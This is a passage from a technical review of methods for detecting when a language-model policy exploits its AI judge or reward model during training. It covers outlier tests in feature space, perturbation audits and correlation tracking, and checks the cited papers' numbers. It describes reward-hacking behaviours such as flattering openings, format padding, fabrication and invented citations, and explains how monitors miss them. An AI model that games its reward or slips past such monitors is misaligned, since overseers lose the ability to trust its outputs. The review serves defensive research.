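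A discriminator's high accuracy at telling old answers from new ones is weak evidence of judge error. Suppose a policy learns in one training run to end every answer with "I hope this helps", which affects neither people's ratings nor the judge's. In another run, it learns to open every answer with a compliment that the judge overrates by two points. If the starting policy did neither, a good discriminator would separate old answers from new ones perfectly in both runs, but the judge's average error would stay the same in the first run and rise by two points in the second.

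A better discriminator cannot fix this, because the best accuracy that any discriminator can reach is 1/2 + TV/2, which depends on the two distributions of text but not on the judge's errors. An accuracy of 98.9% means that TV is at least 0.978. If the judge's errors span two points, the bound on the full text then means that the average error could have changed by nearly two points or not at all. Low accuracy from the best possible discriminator would be reassuring, because TV would then be small, but a weaker discriminator may have low accuracy only because it failed to learn the difference.

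There is little reason to expect that harmful changes are usually larger than harmless ones, so a test of intermediate sensitivity can't be relied on to separate them. In Adeola's experiments, a false fact usually moved the embedding less than a faithful rewrite did. Training also produces both kinds of change at once. Suppose a policy learns to explain its answers more fully, which moves the average embedding by 0.5 standard deviations and leaves judge error unchanged. Under the same assumptions as before, a search in all directions would detect this shift with about 900 outputs per group.

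If the policy then learns an exploit that moves the average by 0.1 standard deviations in a new direction, the squared distance from the starting policy rises from 0.25 to 0.26. A sample of 22,500 outputs per group would be enough to detect the exploit by itself, but here the rise is only about as large as the estimate's standard error. The detector had already triggered before the exploit appeared, and its reading barely changes afterwards. A threshold high enough that the fuller explanations don't trigger the detector would also be too high to detect the exploit if it had appeared alone.

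## Does it help to test in the judge's own feature space?

Before a neural network judge produces a score, it turns the response into a long list of internal numbers, called activations. The activations in one layer form a vector, much like an embedding, and the space of possible vectors is the judge's feature space. A team that has access to the judge's weights can run any of the earlier tests on these vectors. (A team that rents its judge through an API usually cannot read them.)

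Testing in the judge's last layer is attractive because the judge computes the score from that layer, so the layer must keep whatever affects the score. A general-purpose embedding might give a plain answer and its formatted version almost the same vector, but if the judge scores them 6 and 8, their vectors in its last layer must differ.

For a standard reward model, there is even a minimum distance. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last layer's features, J(y) = w · h(y) plus a constant, where h(y) is the feature vector and w holds the weights. Let D(y) be the Mahalanobis distance of h(y) from the features of the calibration responses. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

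D(y) ≥ |J(y) − average J| / (standard deviation of J)

where the average and standard deviation run over the calibration set. A response that scores two standard deviations above average must therefore lie at least two standard deviations from the center of feature space.

This minimum can be small. If scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a feature that adds half a point has to move a response by only a third of a standard deviation. The minimum is the same for a real improvement worth half a point. A test that looked only along the direction of w would be black-box shift detection on the judge's scores, and it would flag any training run that was working. So testing in the judge's feature space helps only if exploits also change the features in ways that real improvements do not.

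### The dispute over altered images

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, tested whether MMD could detect inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier. They argued that it should. If the altered inputs had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would classify them correctly, as it does the training data. It gets them wrong, so the distributions must differ, and a consistent test will detect the difference given enough data.

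The same reasoning applies to a judge, but it doesn't show how large the difference is or how many outputs a test needs to find it.

In these experiments, MMD detected with confidence groups of only 50 altered inputs in handwritten digits, Android malware data and medical data. It compared the inputs themselves, not the classifier's features. Grosse and colleagues also trained classifiers with an extra category for altered inputs, and these caught more than 80% of them on two of the three datasets.

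Carlini and Wagner cast doubt on this finding the same year with a negative result on MMD, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that attacks using heavier optimization can evade their approach. But stronger attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues found that the standard test failed on the CIFAR-10 photographs even against the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that Grosse and colleagues had used. Photographs vary much more than handwritten digits do, so a slight alteration probably stands out less among them.

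Gao and colleagues blame three features of the earlier tests. The tests used a Gaussian kernel, which compares images uniformly rather than giving more weight to the regions where the two sets differ. Nobody had tuned the kernel's bandwidth, and the shuffling procedure assumed that the images were independent.

### A kernel built on the classifier's features

Their repair, semantic-aware MMD, measures similarity with the features of a classifier trained on ordinary images. In the main experiments, these come from the second-to-last layer of the network that the attacks target. In simplified form, the kernel is

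k(x, y) = [(1 − ε) · s(x, y) + ε] · q(x, y)

Here s is the similarity of two images' features, q is a Gaussian similarity and ε is a small number. Two images count as similar mainly if the classifier represents them similarly. ε and q preserve the guarantee that MMD is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

The test then tunes the kernel on part of the data. It chooses the settings that maximize the estimated MMD² divided by its standard deviation, since a high ratio means the difference is large relative to sampling noise. In the main experiments, Gao and colleagues tuned the kernel on 500 ordinary and 500 altered images and ran the test on other images. To handle dependence, they replaced shuffling with the wild bootstrap, which multiplies the observations by random weights that are correlated from one observation to the next.

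Gao and colleagues report power only in graphs, where semantic-aware MMD has the highest power in most settings. Its false alarm rate stays close to the intended 5%, at 5.3% on photographs of house numbers and 4.9% on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. Its higher power therefore doesn't come from raising more false alarms.

The share of the gain that comes from the classifier's features is harder to determine, since tuning an ordinary kernel already helped. In one set of experiments, Gao and colleagues removed the feature-based part of their kernel. Power fell in most cases but rose for the smallest alterations. They suggest that a slight alteration changes the classifier's features only slightly, so a kernel learned from the pixels can detect it more easily.

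They also tried MMD with features based on Mahalanobis distances. That version flagged ordinary images far more than 5% of the time, apparently because the features responded to any disturbance.

### How far images carry over to text

The reasons that the classifier's features worked so well on images may not hold for a judge.

When an attacker slightly alters a photograph of a cat, the correct label is still "cat", so any large movement in the classifier's features is a sign of trouble. During training, however, the correct score for a policy's answers is supposed to change. A policy that learns to check its arithmetic should move towards the region of the judge's feature space where good answers lie, and so should one that learns only to make its arithmetic look checked.

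Successful attacks also change the category a classifier assigns, which usually takes a large change in its last-layer features. Plots by Gao and colleagues show ordinary images clustered by category and altered images without that structure. An exploit of an AI judge, by contrast, may raise a score by only half a point, and the overrated answer may land among answers that deserve that score.

Exploits may be easier to detect in text than in images because a policy tends to learn patterns that it repeats across many prompts, while an image attacker computes a separate alteration for each image. If a pattern moves every response in a similar direction in feature space, averaging over responses makes it easier to find. This argument is only plausible, and testing it requires experiments on reward models.

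### InfoRM and the information bottleneck

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built InfoRM, a reward model whose features are meant to show exploits. It passes each response through an information bottleneck, a layer that training penalizes for carrying information.

For each response, the first part of the model (the encoder) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of K features. The model draws a random value for each feature from the corresponding normal distribution and computes the score from these values alone. Training on a pair of answers, one chosen by people and one rejected, maximizes

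log σ(J(chosen) − J(rejected)) − η · (KL for the chosen answer + KL for the rejected answer)

The first part rewards the model for predicting the human choice. The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. Each KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for an answer is from the same standard normal distribution. The weight η sets how strongly the objective penalizes that distance.

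A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 incurs no penalty, but it carries no information about the answer. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 carries a clear signal and incurs a penalty of 2.3 nats. Training keeps such a feature only if it improves the predictions of human choices by more than η times that penalty, so features that don't help with those predictions tend to disappear.

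The bottleneck can keep any feature that helps predict which answers the labellers of the training pairs preferred, even if that feature is a bad reason to prefer an answer. If they tended to pick longer answers, length can be one of those features. But policies trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained against a standard reward model, so the bottleneck does seem to remove some of the reward for length.

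InfoRM improved accuracy modestly. For the reward models built on Llama2-7B, accuracy on held-out pairs from one of the training datasets was 73.7% with InfoRM and 73.6% without it. On Reward Bench, a benchmark with a different mix of answers, it was 68.7% with InfoRM and 64.9% without. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on Reward Bench was 78.5% with InfoRM and 77.3% without.

### The outlier test

To monitor a run, Miao and colleagues calculate each new response's squared Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's responses in InfoRM's feature space. If the starting policy's features follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, its squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The test uses this distribution to calculate a p-value for each new response, and flags the response if its p-value is below a cut-off such as 0.01.

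The Mahalanobis outlier proportion (MOP) is the share of responses flagged. With a cut-off of 0.01, it should be about 1% if the policy has not changed.

A compressed representation could help here by reducing noise. Suppose an exploit moves every response by two standard deviations along one feature direction and changes nothing else. The other directions add only noise to the distance, so the more of them there are, the smaller the share of responses the detector flags.

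| Feature directions | Share flagged before the exploit | Share flagged after it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 28% |
| 10 | 1% | 8% |
| 64 | 1% | 2.6% |
| 1,024 | 1% | 1.3% |

With 1,024 directions, the exploit hardly changes the MOP, even though every response contains it. Removing directions unrelated to human preferences makes the exploit easier to detect, but if the direction that carries the exploit is also removed, the exploit becomes undetectable. The outlier test also examines responses one at a time, so comparing the average features before and after training would detect this particular shift more easily.

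Miao and colleagues process the features before testing them. They apply a mapping that preserves local structure and makes exploits stand out more, and they keep only samples within a high-probability region so that the distribution looks more normal. If this filter trims the starting policy's responses, their measured spread will be too small and the test will flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. A team using the method should therefore measure the MOP on a separate batch of responses from the starting policy instead of assuming it is 1%.

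### What the outliers revealed

Miao and colleagues trained policies based on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and checked each one's pattern of outliers on fifteen datasets. They identified exploits by giving GPT-4 a list of known symptoms: excessive caution, missing the point of the request, and wordy or repetitive text.

Responses that GPT-4 labelled as exploits lay much further from the starting policy's responses than other trained responses did. As policies trained against a standard reward model, the MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. Their quality, measured by how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to the starting policy's, fell late in training. Miao and colleagues propose using the MOP for early stopping, which could work if the MOP reliably rises before quality has fallen far.

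The distance measure made a large difference. With Llama2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, Mahalanobis distance separated the labelled exploits from other responses. The groups overlapped heavily under Euclidean distance, and nearly all responses had cosine distances close to zero. This is probably because the directions with the most variation dominate Euclidean and cosine distances. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset.

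Miao and colleagues also looked at a standard reward model's features. Exploits did not stand out reliably there, because the responses were more scattered and many outliers were not exploits. The researchers conclude that the pattern is unique to InfoRM's compressed features. Their evidence is a pair of plots made with t-SNE, a method that reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep neighbors together, but can distort the distances between groups. Detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate would be stronger evidence, so a standard reward model's features may be more useful than the plots suggest.

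The labels also limit what the result shows. A general-purpose embedding or a simple word count might catch many refusals and long, repetitive answers too. GPT-4's labels did not target exploits such as a phrase the judge favors or a header that earns an undeserved half point. Any that were present counted as normal responses, so the plots cannot show whether the test would have found them.

### Whose features were they?

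In the clearest cases, the policy had trained against a standard reward model, and the team examined its responses with InfoRM, a separate reward model that the policy wasn't exploiting. The inequality at the start of this section doesn't apply to a second model, because a change in the responses that raises one model's score need not change the other's features. Many exploits showed up anyway, which is encouraging, although GPT-4's labels were skewed toward obvious ones.

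When InfoRM itself supplied the rewards, its features were the judge's own. On general and helpfulness prompts, outliers were rare and quality, as judged by GPT-4, did not fall late in training. On prompts that test whether a model avoids harm, responses drifted slightly from the starting policy's, outliers appeared, and quality fell somewhat late in training. This overlap is the most direct evidence that a judge's own features can reveal exploitation of that judge, but the effect was mild and the quality judgments again came from GPT-4.

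### Far away is not the same as wrong

Inferring an exploit from unusual features also needs support. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) criticizes a similar inference in image classification. Many detectors classify an input as coming from a different distribution if its features are far from those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that training a network to separate known categories doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes them from everything else.

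In one demonstration, a network trained on images of airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen dog as more unusual than a randomly chosen image from the familiar classes.

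A judge can have the same blind spot. If its training data never required it to distinguish sound reasoning from confident but faulty reasoning, it may give both kinds of answer almost the same features and the same high score. The faulty answers are then in the error region, but the same gap in training that caused the error prevents any test on those features from finding them.

Li and colleagues tested how common this problem is with four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained a linear classifier on the networks' features for both familiar and unfamiliar images to tell the two apart. Even this classifier made many mistakes on the harder collections. They treat these errors as unavoidable for any method that uses the same features.

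They also found that some features carry no useful information but still add to the distance. When they kept only the directions that best separated one unfamiliar dataset, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one dataset often made detection worse on another. The designers of an ordinary detector can't choose these directions in advance, because they don't know what unfamiliar data it will encounter.

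A team monitoring a policy has an advantage here because it already has a large sample of the new outputs. It can train a discriminator on the judge's features to learn which directions have changed. The tuning step in semantic-aware MMD also uses such a sample. But the directions that changed most may reflect real improvements rather than exploits.

### When distance does limit judge error

Miao and colleagues have a theoretical argument that links distance to error more closely. They assume that the correct score is a weighted sum of the same features that the reward model uses, so the model can be wrong only about the weights. They also assume that the preference data come from the starting policy and that the features average zero. Under these assumptions, the preference data limit how wrong the weights can be, which implies

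|J(y) − H(y)| ≤ C · D(y)

for some constant C. The limit is tight for responses that resemble the starting policy's and loose for unusual ones. Labels pin down the weights well in directions where the training responses varied and poorly where they hardly varied, and Mahalanobis distance grows fastest in the poorly covered directions.

The argument depends mostly on its assumption about the correct score, which requires the features to contain everything that people care about. Ackermann and colleagues assumed the opposite in their account of judge error, that no reward model of the chosen design can reproduce human judgement exactly. If a judge's features represent headers but not the quality of reasoning, a badly reasoned answer with headers can be an ordinary distance from the center and still have a large error in its score.

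A large distance doesn't prove an error either. The inequality sets only an upper limit on the error, so an unusual response may still have an accurate score. For example, a policy that finds a better way to explain a proof could produce outliers. The outlier test is therefore best suited to finding responses for people to check. A small distance is reassuring only about exploits that the judge's features can represent.

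Comparing responses with equal scores might make such a test more specific. In the earlier example, formatted 6s rose from 5% to 50% of the responses that the judge scored as 8. The average score in this group did not change, but the judge's features probably did, because it was giving the same score for different reasons. The team could then tell that the mix of reasons had changed, but not whether the new reasons were bad. To learn which attributes the judge was rewarding, the team would have to edit responses and rescore them.

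### The policy's activations

A monitor can also read the policy's activations instead of the judge's. The lie detectors in Hollinsworth and colleagues' experiments read a model's activations. Such a classifier can learn to recognize exploits from labelled examples, but it may miss kinds that the examples don't include.

A policy can also exploit a judge without lying. It can learn to add headers because headers earned higher scores, with no internal sign that it is deceiving anyone. Since training changes the policy, a classifier fitted to its activations at one checkpoint may work less well at the next. The judge stays fixed during training, so its features mean the same thing throughout the run and are easier to compare over time.

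### When the detector becomes part of the reward

Miao and colleagues also use the distance during training, subtracting γ · D(y) from each response's reward, where γ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy then gains little from an exploit that takes it far from the starting policy in InfoRM's feature space.

GPT-4's comparisons suggest that the penalty helps where InfoRM alone had trouble. With Llama2-7B on the harm-avoidance prompts, GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the penalty better in 39.2% of comparisons and the one trained without it better in 16.3%, with the rest tied. On AlpacaFarm, the split was nearly even, at 28.6% to 27.6%. The penalty also did better than the usual KL penalty on the helpfulness prompts, winning 57.0% of comparisons and losing 13.0%.

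The MOP was lowest for policies trained with the distance penalty, and Miao and colleagues take this to confirm that the penalty reduces exploitation. But a policy that loses reward for distance will produce fewer distant responses whether or not it stops exploiting the judge. An exploit that keeps its features close to the starting policy's incurs little penalty, so training favors the exploits that the outlier test is least able to detect. A team that uses the distance as a penalty needs some other measure, such as fresh human labels, to check whether the judge is still accurate.

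## Can perturbing outputs show what the judge is rewarding?

A team can test whether a judge rewards an attribute by changing only that attribute in a response and having the judge score the response again. If an answer gets an 8 with bullet points and a 6 in plain paragraphs, the bullets raised the score by two.

Call the original response y and the edited one y′. If careful human raters would give both the same score, that score cancels when the team subtracts:

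J(y) − J(y′) = b(y) − b(y′)

So the change in the judge's score equals the difference between its errors on the two versions, and the team can measure it without new human labels. But this doesn't give either error separately. The judge might overrate the bulleted answer by two points, or score it correctly and underrate the plain one by the same amount.

Most of the evidence on perturbing outputs comes from language models and their judges, so it applies more directly here than results on images do. But researchers have usually edited stored answers rather than following a policy through training, with the Evaluator Stress Test as the main exception.

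### How the Evaluator Stress Test works

Akter and colleagues designed the stress test to flag individual responses whose scores depend too much on format. For each response, a program makes five of the format edits described earlier and five content edits, which paraphrase the text or extract its key information while keeping the layout. The judge scores the versions that pass the audit for meaning, and the program calculates

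Δfmt = J(y) − average score of the format edits

Δcnt = J(y) − average score of the content edits

G = Δfmt / (Δfmt + Δcnt + ε)

where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A positive Δfmt means that the response lost points when its format changed. G is supposed to give the share of the score's sensitivity that comes from format, and the test flags a response if G exceeds a threshold. Akter and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on human-labelled examples, which was 0.6.

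They combined the stress test with two other detectors. One, correlation tracking, compares the judge's scores with human scores and flags unusually large drops in their correlation. The other flags answers that become more accurate while the reasoning behind them gets worse.

### Results from 32 training conditions

The experiments covered summarization, instruction following, safety refusals and long answers with citations. Akter and colleagues trained Llama-3 models of two sizes against two judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B. Half of the conditions used reinforcement learning, and the other half used direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They sampled outputs at ten checkpoints per condition. Three people annotated each of 1,200 pairs of responses, and 17.1% of the pairs counted as exploits.

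On summaries, the correlation between GPT-4's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the Llama judge's correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Correlation tracking raised an alarm at checkpoint 4 for GPT-4 and checkpoint 3 for Llama. Across all conditions, the median alarm came three checkpoints before people began to prefer the comparison answers to the policy's.

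In the main results, 74.2% of the responses the system flagged were exploits (precision), and it flagged 78.6% of all exploits (recall). The table compares the F1 scores of several methods.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.534 |
| KL-based method | 0.652 |
| Disagreement among several reward models | 0.687 |
| Combined system without the stress test | 0.694 |
| Combined system | 0.734 |

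The stress test therefore adds 0.04 to the F1 of the system it is part of. This is more than either of the other two detectors adds, but much less than the gap between 0.734 and the score for length alone.

The combined system also worked fairly well on unfamiliar edits. Akter and colleagues replaced the usual edits with changes in formality, sentence order and connecting words such as "however", and kept the threshold the same. F1 fell only to 0.709.

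The 74.2% precision depends on how common exploits are. Out of 1,000 responses with 171 exploits, the system would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 47, a false alarm rate of 5.6%. If only 10 of the 1,000 were exploits, as might happen early in training, the same system would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 56, so only one flag in eight would be right.

Akter and colleagues also used the detectors to intervene during training. When the system flagged more than a tenth of the sampled outputs, they reduced the scores of exploitative outputs by 20%, varied the judge or filtered the data. People preferred the policy's answers in 60.4% of comparisons with these interventions, 52.1% without them and 54.2% with extra computation alone. Because people made these comparisons, the gain doesn't depend on the detector's readings. But the study didn't test applying the penalty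 or varying the judge all the time, so it is unclear how much the alarms contributed.

### Numbers that do not fit together

Some of the paper's results conflict. The headline precision and recall imply an F1 of 0.763, not 0.734. This precision and recall are identical to those for summarization with GPT-4 as judge, and they cannot be an overall average because every other combination of task and judge scored lower. The F1 of 0.734 corresponds to a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%. That score is for all three detectors combined, although the paper sometimes attributes it to the stress test.

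The paper also reports 0.734 and 0.534 as AUROC values, though AUROC and F1 measure different things. Elsewhere, recall rises from 75.2% to 78.6% as the threshold increases from 0.5 to 0.6. That can't happen with a fixed detector and fixed data, because raising the threshold can't flag more responses.

The early warnings from correlation tracking came at checkpoints 3 and 4, but the published procedure uses checkpoints 1 to 5 to calibrate the detectors and allows alarms only from checkpoint 6. The procedure also makes human labels optional after calibration, but correlation tracking always needs them because it measures correlation with human scores.

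These conflicts are a reason to treat differences of a few hundredths in F1 as unproven until somebody repeats the experiments, but they don't show that the method fails.

### What goes wrong with the ratio

The formula for G has a more basic problem. Akter and colleagues state that G lies between 0 and 1, but it falls outside that range whenever Δfmt and Δcnt have opposite signs. In their example of an exploit, Δfmt is 0.31 and Δcnt is −0.12, so G is about 1.6. The first two rows of the table come from their examples, and the others are invented. All the rows ignore ε.

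| Δfmt | Δcnt | G | Flagged at 0.6? | Effect of the edits on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | −0.12 | 1.63 | Yes | Changing the format cost 0.31 points |
| 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.35 | No | Changing the content cost more than changing the format |
| 0.31 | −0.40 | −3.44 | No | Changing the format still cost 0.31 points |
| −0.30 | −0.10 | 0.75 | Yes | Both kinds of edit raised the score |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | Yes | Changing the format cost almost nothing |

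The third response gains as much from its format as the first does, but the test doesn't flag it because paraphrasing happened to raise its score. The test flags the fourth response even though its format lowered its score.

Reversing the signs of both differences leaves G unchanged, so G can't show whether a response gained or lost from its format. This matters for the summaries mentioned earlier, whose scores rose by 0.23 after format edits (Δfmt = −0.23) and fell by 0.08 after content edits (Δcnt = 0.08). Akter and colleagues interpret the result as format exploitation. The format edits added bullets and headers, so the higher scores suggest that the judge rewards them, but also that the summaries were not yet collecting the full reward. To find out what a policy has already gained from formatting, a team has to remove the formatting it uses.

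The content edits don't quite measure content, either. They must preserve meaning to pass the audit, so a good judge should score a sound answer and its paraphrase nearly the same. Δcnt is then close to zero, and even a trivial preference for the original format pushes G towards 1, as in the last row. A team would learn more from the two differences than from their ratio.

Akter and colleagues also give a mathematical guarantee. If G exceeds the threshold τ, then, leaving out a term for mistakes by the audit,

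average judge error ≥ τ/(1 − τ) · Δcnt − δ

where δ allows for small changes in human-rated quality and is at most 0.15. With τ = 0.6 and δ at its maximum, the right-hand side is 1.5 · Δcnt − 0.15. For their example of an exploit it is −0.33, so the guarantee says only that the judge doesn't underrate such responses by more than 0.33 on average. That is compatible with no error at all. The limit rises above zero only if Δcnt is greater than 0.1.

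The proof also drops the judge's error on the reformatted version, which is valid only if the judge doesn't underrate that version. Suppose people give an answer a 6 with or without headers, while the judge gives it a 6 with headers and a 4 without. If the original answer has headers, the format sensitivity is 2 even though the judge scored the original correctly.

### Exploits that survive reformatting

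When a program reformats a response as bullet points, any confident falsehood in it remains. If the judge scored the original as though the falsehood were true, it will probably give the new version a similar score. Paraphrasing won't expose the exploit either. To measure this limitation, Akter and colleagues built three sets of 150 responses with exploits that don't depend on format. The table gives each method's recall.

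| Exploit | Stress test | Correlation tracking | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent on format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident fabrication | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The stress test caught only 12% to 18% of these exploits, not far above the rate at which the system flags responses that contain no exploit. A different edit, such as deleting an invented citation, might catch more. If the deletion lowers the judge's score, the judge was rewarding the citation, whereas people who knew it was invented would presumably rate the answer higher without it. But someone first has to suspect that citations are being invented and check which ones are real.

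Correlation tracking caught 67% to 71%, because it relies on people to notice that the answers are bad. The idea comes from work on games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compared the reward an agent received with its progress on the real objective, over windows of 50 time steps. Software can calculate that progress in a game, but each comparison for a chatbot requires human ratings.

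Correlation also measures agreement about which responses are better, not whether scores are too high. If every response gains two undeserved points from a new stock opening, the average judge error rises by two points and the correlation stays the same. An exploit is therefore easiest to detect with correlation while only some responses contain it.

The correlation can also fall when the judge is as accurate as before. Suppose the judge's score is the human score plus random noise of a fixed size. If the policy stops writing bad answers and the spread of human scores halves, a correlation of 0.84 drops to 0.61. The drop for GPT-4 was the same, but people's preference for the policy's answers also fell in that experiment, so improvement is an unlikely explanation there. Tracking the average difference between judge and human scores alongside the correlation would distinguish an improved policy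 from a less accurate judge.

### Rewriting twice to isolate an attribute

When a language model edits one attribute of a response, it often changes others too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can distort the result and suggests a correction.

They took film reviews and added typing errors only to those that began with a vowel. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review so that it didn't begin with a vowel, a change that should make no difference to a reward model. In one case the original scored −7.6 and the rewrite −5.6, which looked like a 2-point penalty for starting with a vowel. But GPT-4o had also corrected the typing errors without being asked. When it rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6.

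RATE therefore compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite and ignores the score of the original. Both versions have had their typing errors corrected, so the corrections cancel:

effect of the attribute = J(rewritten twice, attribute restored) − J(rewritten once, attribute removed)

If the original response lacks the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. In the typing-error experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the estimates from single rewrites and from simply comparing the two groups of reviews became steadily worse.

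Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average if the rewriter's side effects do not depend on whether it is adding or removing the attribute, and if they add to the score independently of the attribute. Both assumptions are plausible for typing errors. They are less plausible for length, because a rewriter that lengthens an answer may add useful detail that it would not put back after shortening one.

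Reber and colleagues also distinguish the effect on responses that already have the attribute from the effect on those that don't. The stress test mixes these effects when it removes headers from some summaries and adds them to others. The first effect is more useful for monitoring because it estimates what the policy has gained.

On several leading reward models, simple comparisons gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported bias towards long answers may come from comparing long answers with short ones that also differ in other ways. The method is inexpensive, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice with GPT-4o costs about $60. But it estimates only what the reward model rewards, so it cannot distinguish a desirable effect, such as a large one for helpfulness, from an undeserved bonus.

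### Testing whether edits change the judge's preferences

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of answers where the better one is already known. It measures a reward model's confidence in the better answer as σ(J(better) − J(worse)), where σ is the logistic function. A lead of one point gives a confidence of 0.73, and a lead of half a point 0.62. It then edits the pairs and tests whether average confidence falls.

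Five of the edits change the prompt, for example by adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and the other five change the answers. For each of 26 reward models, the table counts the edits that significantly reduced confidence on general chat questions.

| Edit to the answers | Reward models affected, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Translating into another language | 22 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 20 |
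| Converting to markdown | 9 |
| Expanding | 4 |

Zang and colleagues write that 21 of the 26 models were vulnerable to both prompt edits and answer edits, but their detailed results show significant effects from both kinds of edit for only 15.

Many reward models could overrate markdown and length even though the numbers for them are small. If an edit gives both answers in a pair the same bonus, the difference between their scores stays the same, and so does the confidence. A judge that adds half a point to anything with bullets could therefore pass this test, even though training against it would reward a policy for using bullets. The audit finds edits that disrupt the judge's ranking, but a monitor also needs to find edits that raise the score.

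There is some evidence that the audit predicts what happens in training. Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. They trained two policies against each, one on ordinary data and one in an environment that included the edits. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers, having been told to ignore style. The higher the reward model's risk, the worse the policy from the edited environment did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The correlation is strong but rests on ten reward models from the two ends of the scale. The experiment also tested robustness to unusual text, not how far a policy exploits the judge during ordinary training.

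### A paired test on 200 responses

Suppose a team has 200 responses from the current policy that use headers and bullets. Following RATE, it has a language model convert each one to plain paragraphs and then back to the original layout. The judge scores both rewrites. On average, the formatted version scores 0.30 points higher than the plain one, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2. The test statistic that Zang and colleagues use is

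t = 0.30 / (1.2 / √200) = 3.5

If formatting made no difference to the judge, each of the 200 differences would be as likely to be negative as positive. A program can therefore flip the sign of each difference at random, recalculate t and repeat this 9,999 times. If two of the resulting t values are at least 3.5, the p-value is (2 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 0.0003, and the team can be confident that the judge rewards the formatting.

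Pairing helps because both versions of a response have the same subject and reasoning. If the team had instead compared 200 formatted answers with 200 different plain ones, and scores varied with a standard deviation of 1.5, the same gap would have given a t of only 2.0. Averaging also helps, because with a standard deviation of 1.2, a gap of 0.3 in a single response means very little. It is therefore much easier to establish that a policy benefits from formatting than to identify which of its answers do.

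The team still has to check whether human ratings justify the bonus. Suppose people rate both versions of all 200 responses and prefer the formatted ones by 0.05 points on average. The judge's bonus is then 0.25 points too large. If the judge's score difference minus the human score difference has a standard deviation of 1.4 across responses, the 95% confidence interval for this excess runs from about 0.05 to 0.45. So the judge probably overrates formatting, but 200 rated pairs leave the size of the error uncertain.

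We can use this result to estimate how much the judge's average error has changed. If formatted answers rose from 20% to 80% of outputs and the excess is 0.25 points for all of them, this exploit has added about 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 points to the average error.

A team can also run the test before training, by adding and removing formatting in the calibration responses. The judge doesn't change during training, so any bonus it gives formatting at the start will still be there when the policy learns to exploit it. With β = 0.1, the odds formula implies that a bonus of 0.30 would multiply the odds of formatting by exp(3), or about 20, if training reached its optimum and other things were equal. The team could use the test results to choose which attributes to count during the run.

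### Finding attributes that nobody suspected

All of these tests need an attribute to edit, and researchers usually choose it from a list. *BiasReducer* (2026), a method for correcting reward models, uses seven attributes suggested by earlier studies, including length, formatting, confidence and agreement. A list based on earlier studies would probably not have included goblins.

Language models can propose attributes instead. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model two answers to the same prompt and identifies which one the reward model scored higher. The language model describes specific behaviors that might explain the difference. Another language model then adds each behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passes if adding the behavior raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

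GPT-4o's proposed explanations passed both tests only 35% to 38% of the time, depending on the reward model. If edits moved scores up or down at random, about 25% would pass. He and colleagues raised the rate to between 38% and 48% by training smaller models to prefer explanations that had passed. Explanations chosen from a fixed list of attributes passed 19% to 23% of the time. A plausible account of why a judge preferred an answer is therefore weak evidence until someone has tested it with edits.

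From 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model, He and colleagues identified six possible exploits. These included padding, repeating details from the user's question, mentioning related topics nobody asked about, and attaching precise figures to uncertainty. In one example of assertive wording, "you can expect" becomes "you should expect", which would barely change the embedding of a long answer.

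They also used the six attributes to retrain the reward model, adding them to rejected answers so that it would learn not to reward these attributes. Its accuracy on a benchmark of exploits rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from further training of any kind. He and colleagues credit earlier work by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) with a related method, in which language models repeatedly propose and check possible biases.

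These methods look for differences between high-scoring and low-scoring answers, so they are poorly suited to an exploit that has already spread to nearly every response. If all the current answers open with the same compliment, which the judge overrates, the compliment won't distinguish high-scoring answers from low-scoring ones. Comparing old outputs with new ones would reveal it. No published work seems to have tested this approach on a policy trained against a judge, but a team could assemble it from existing parts.

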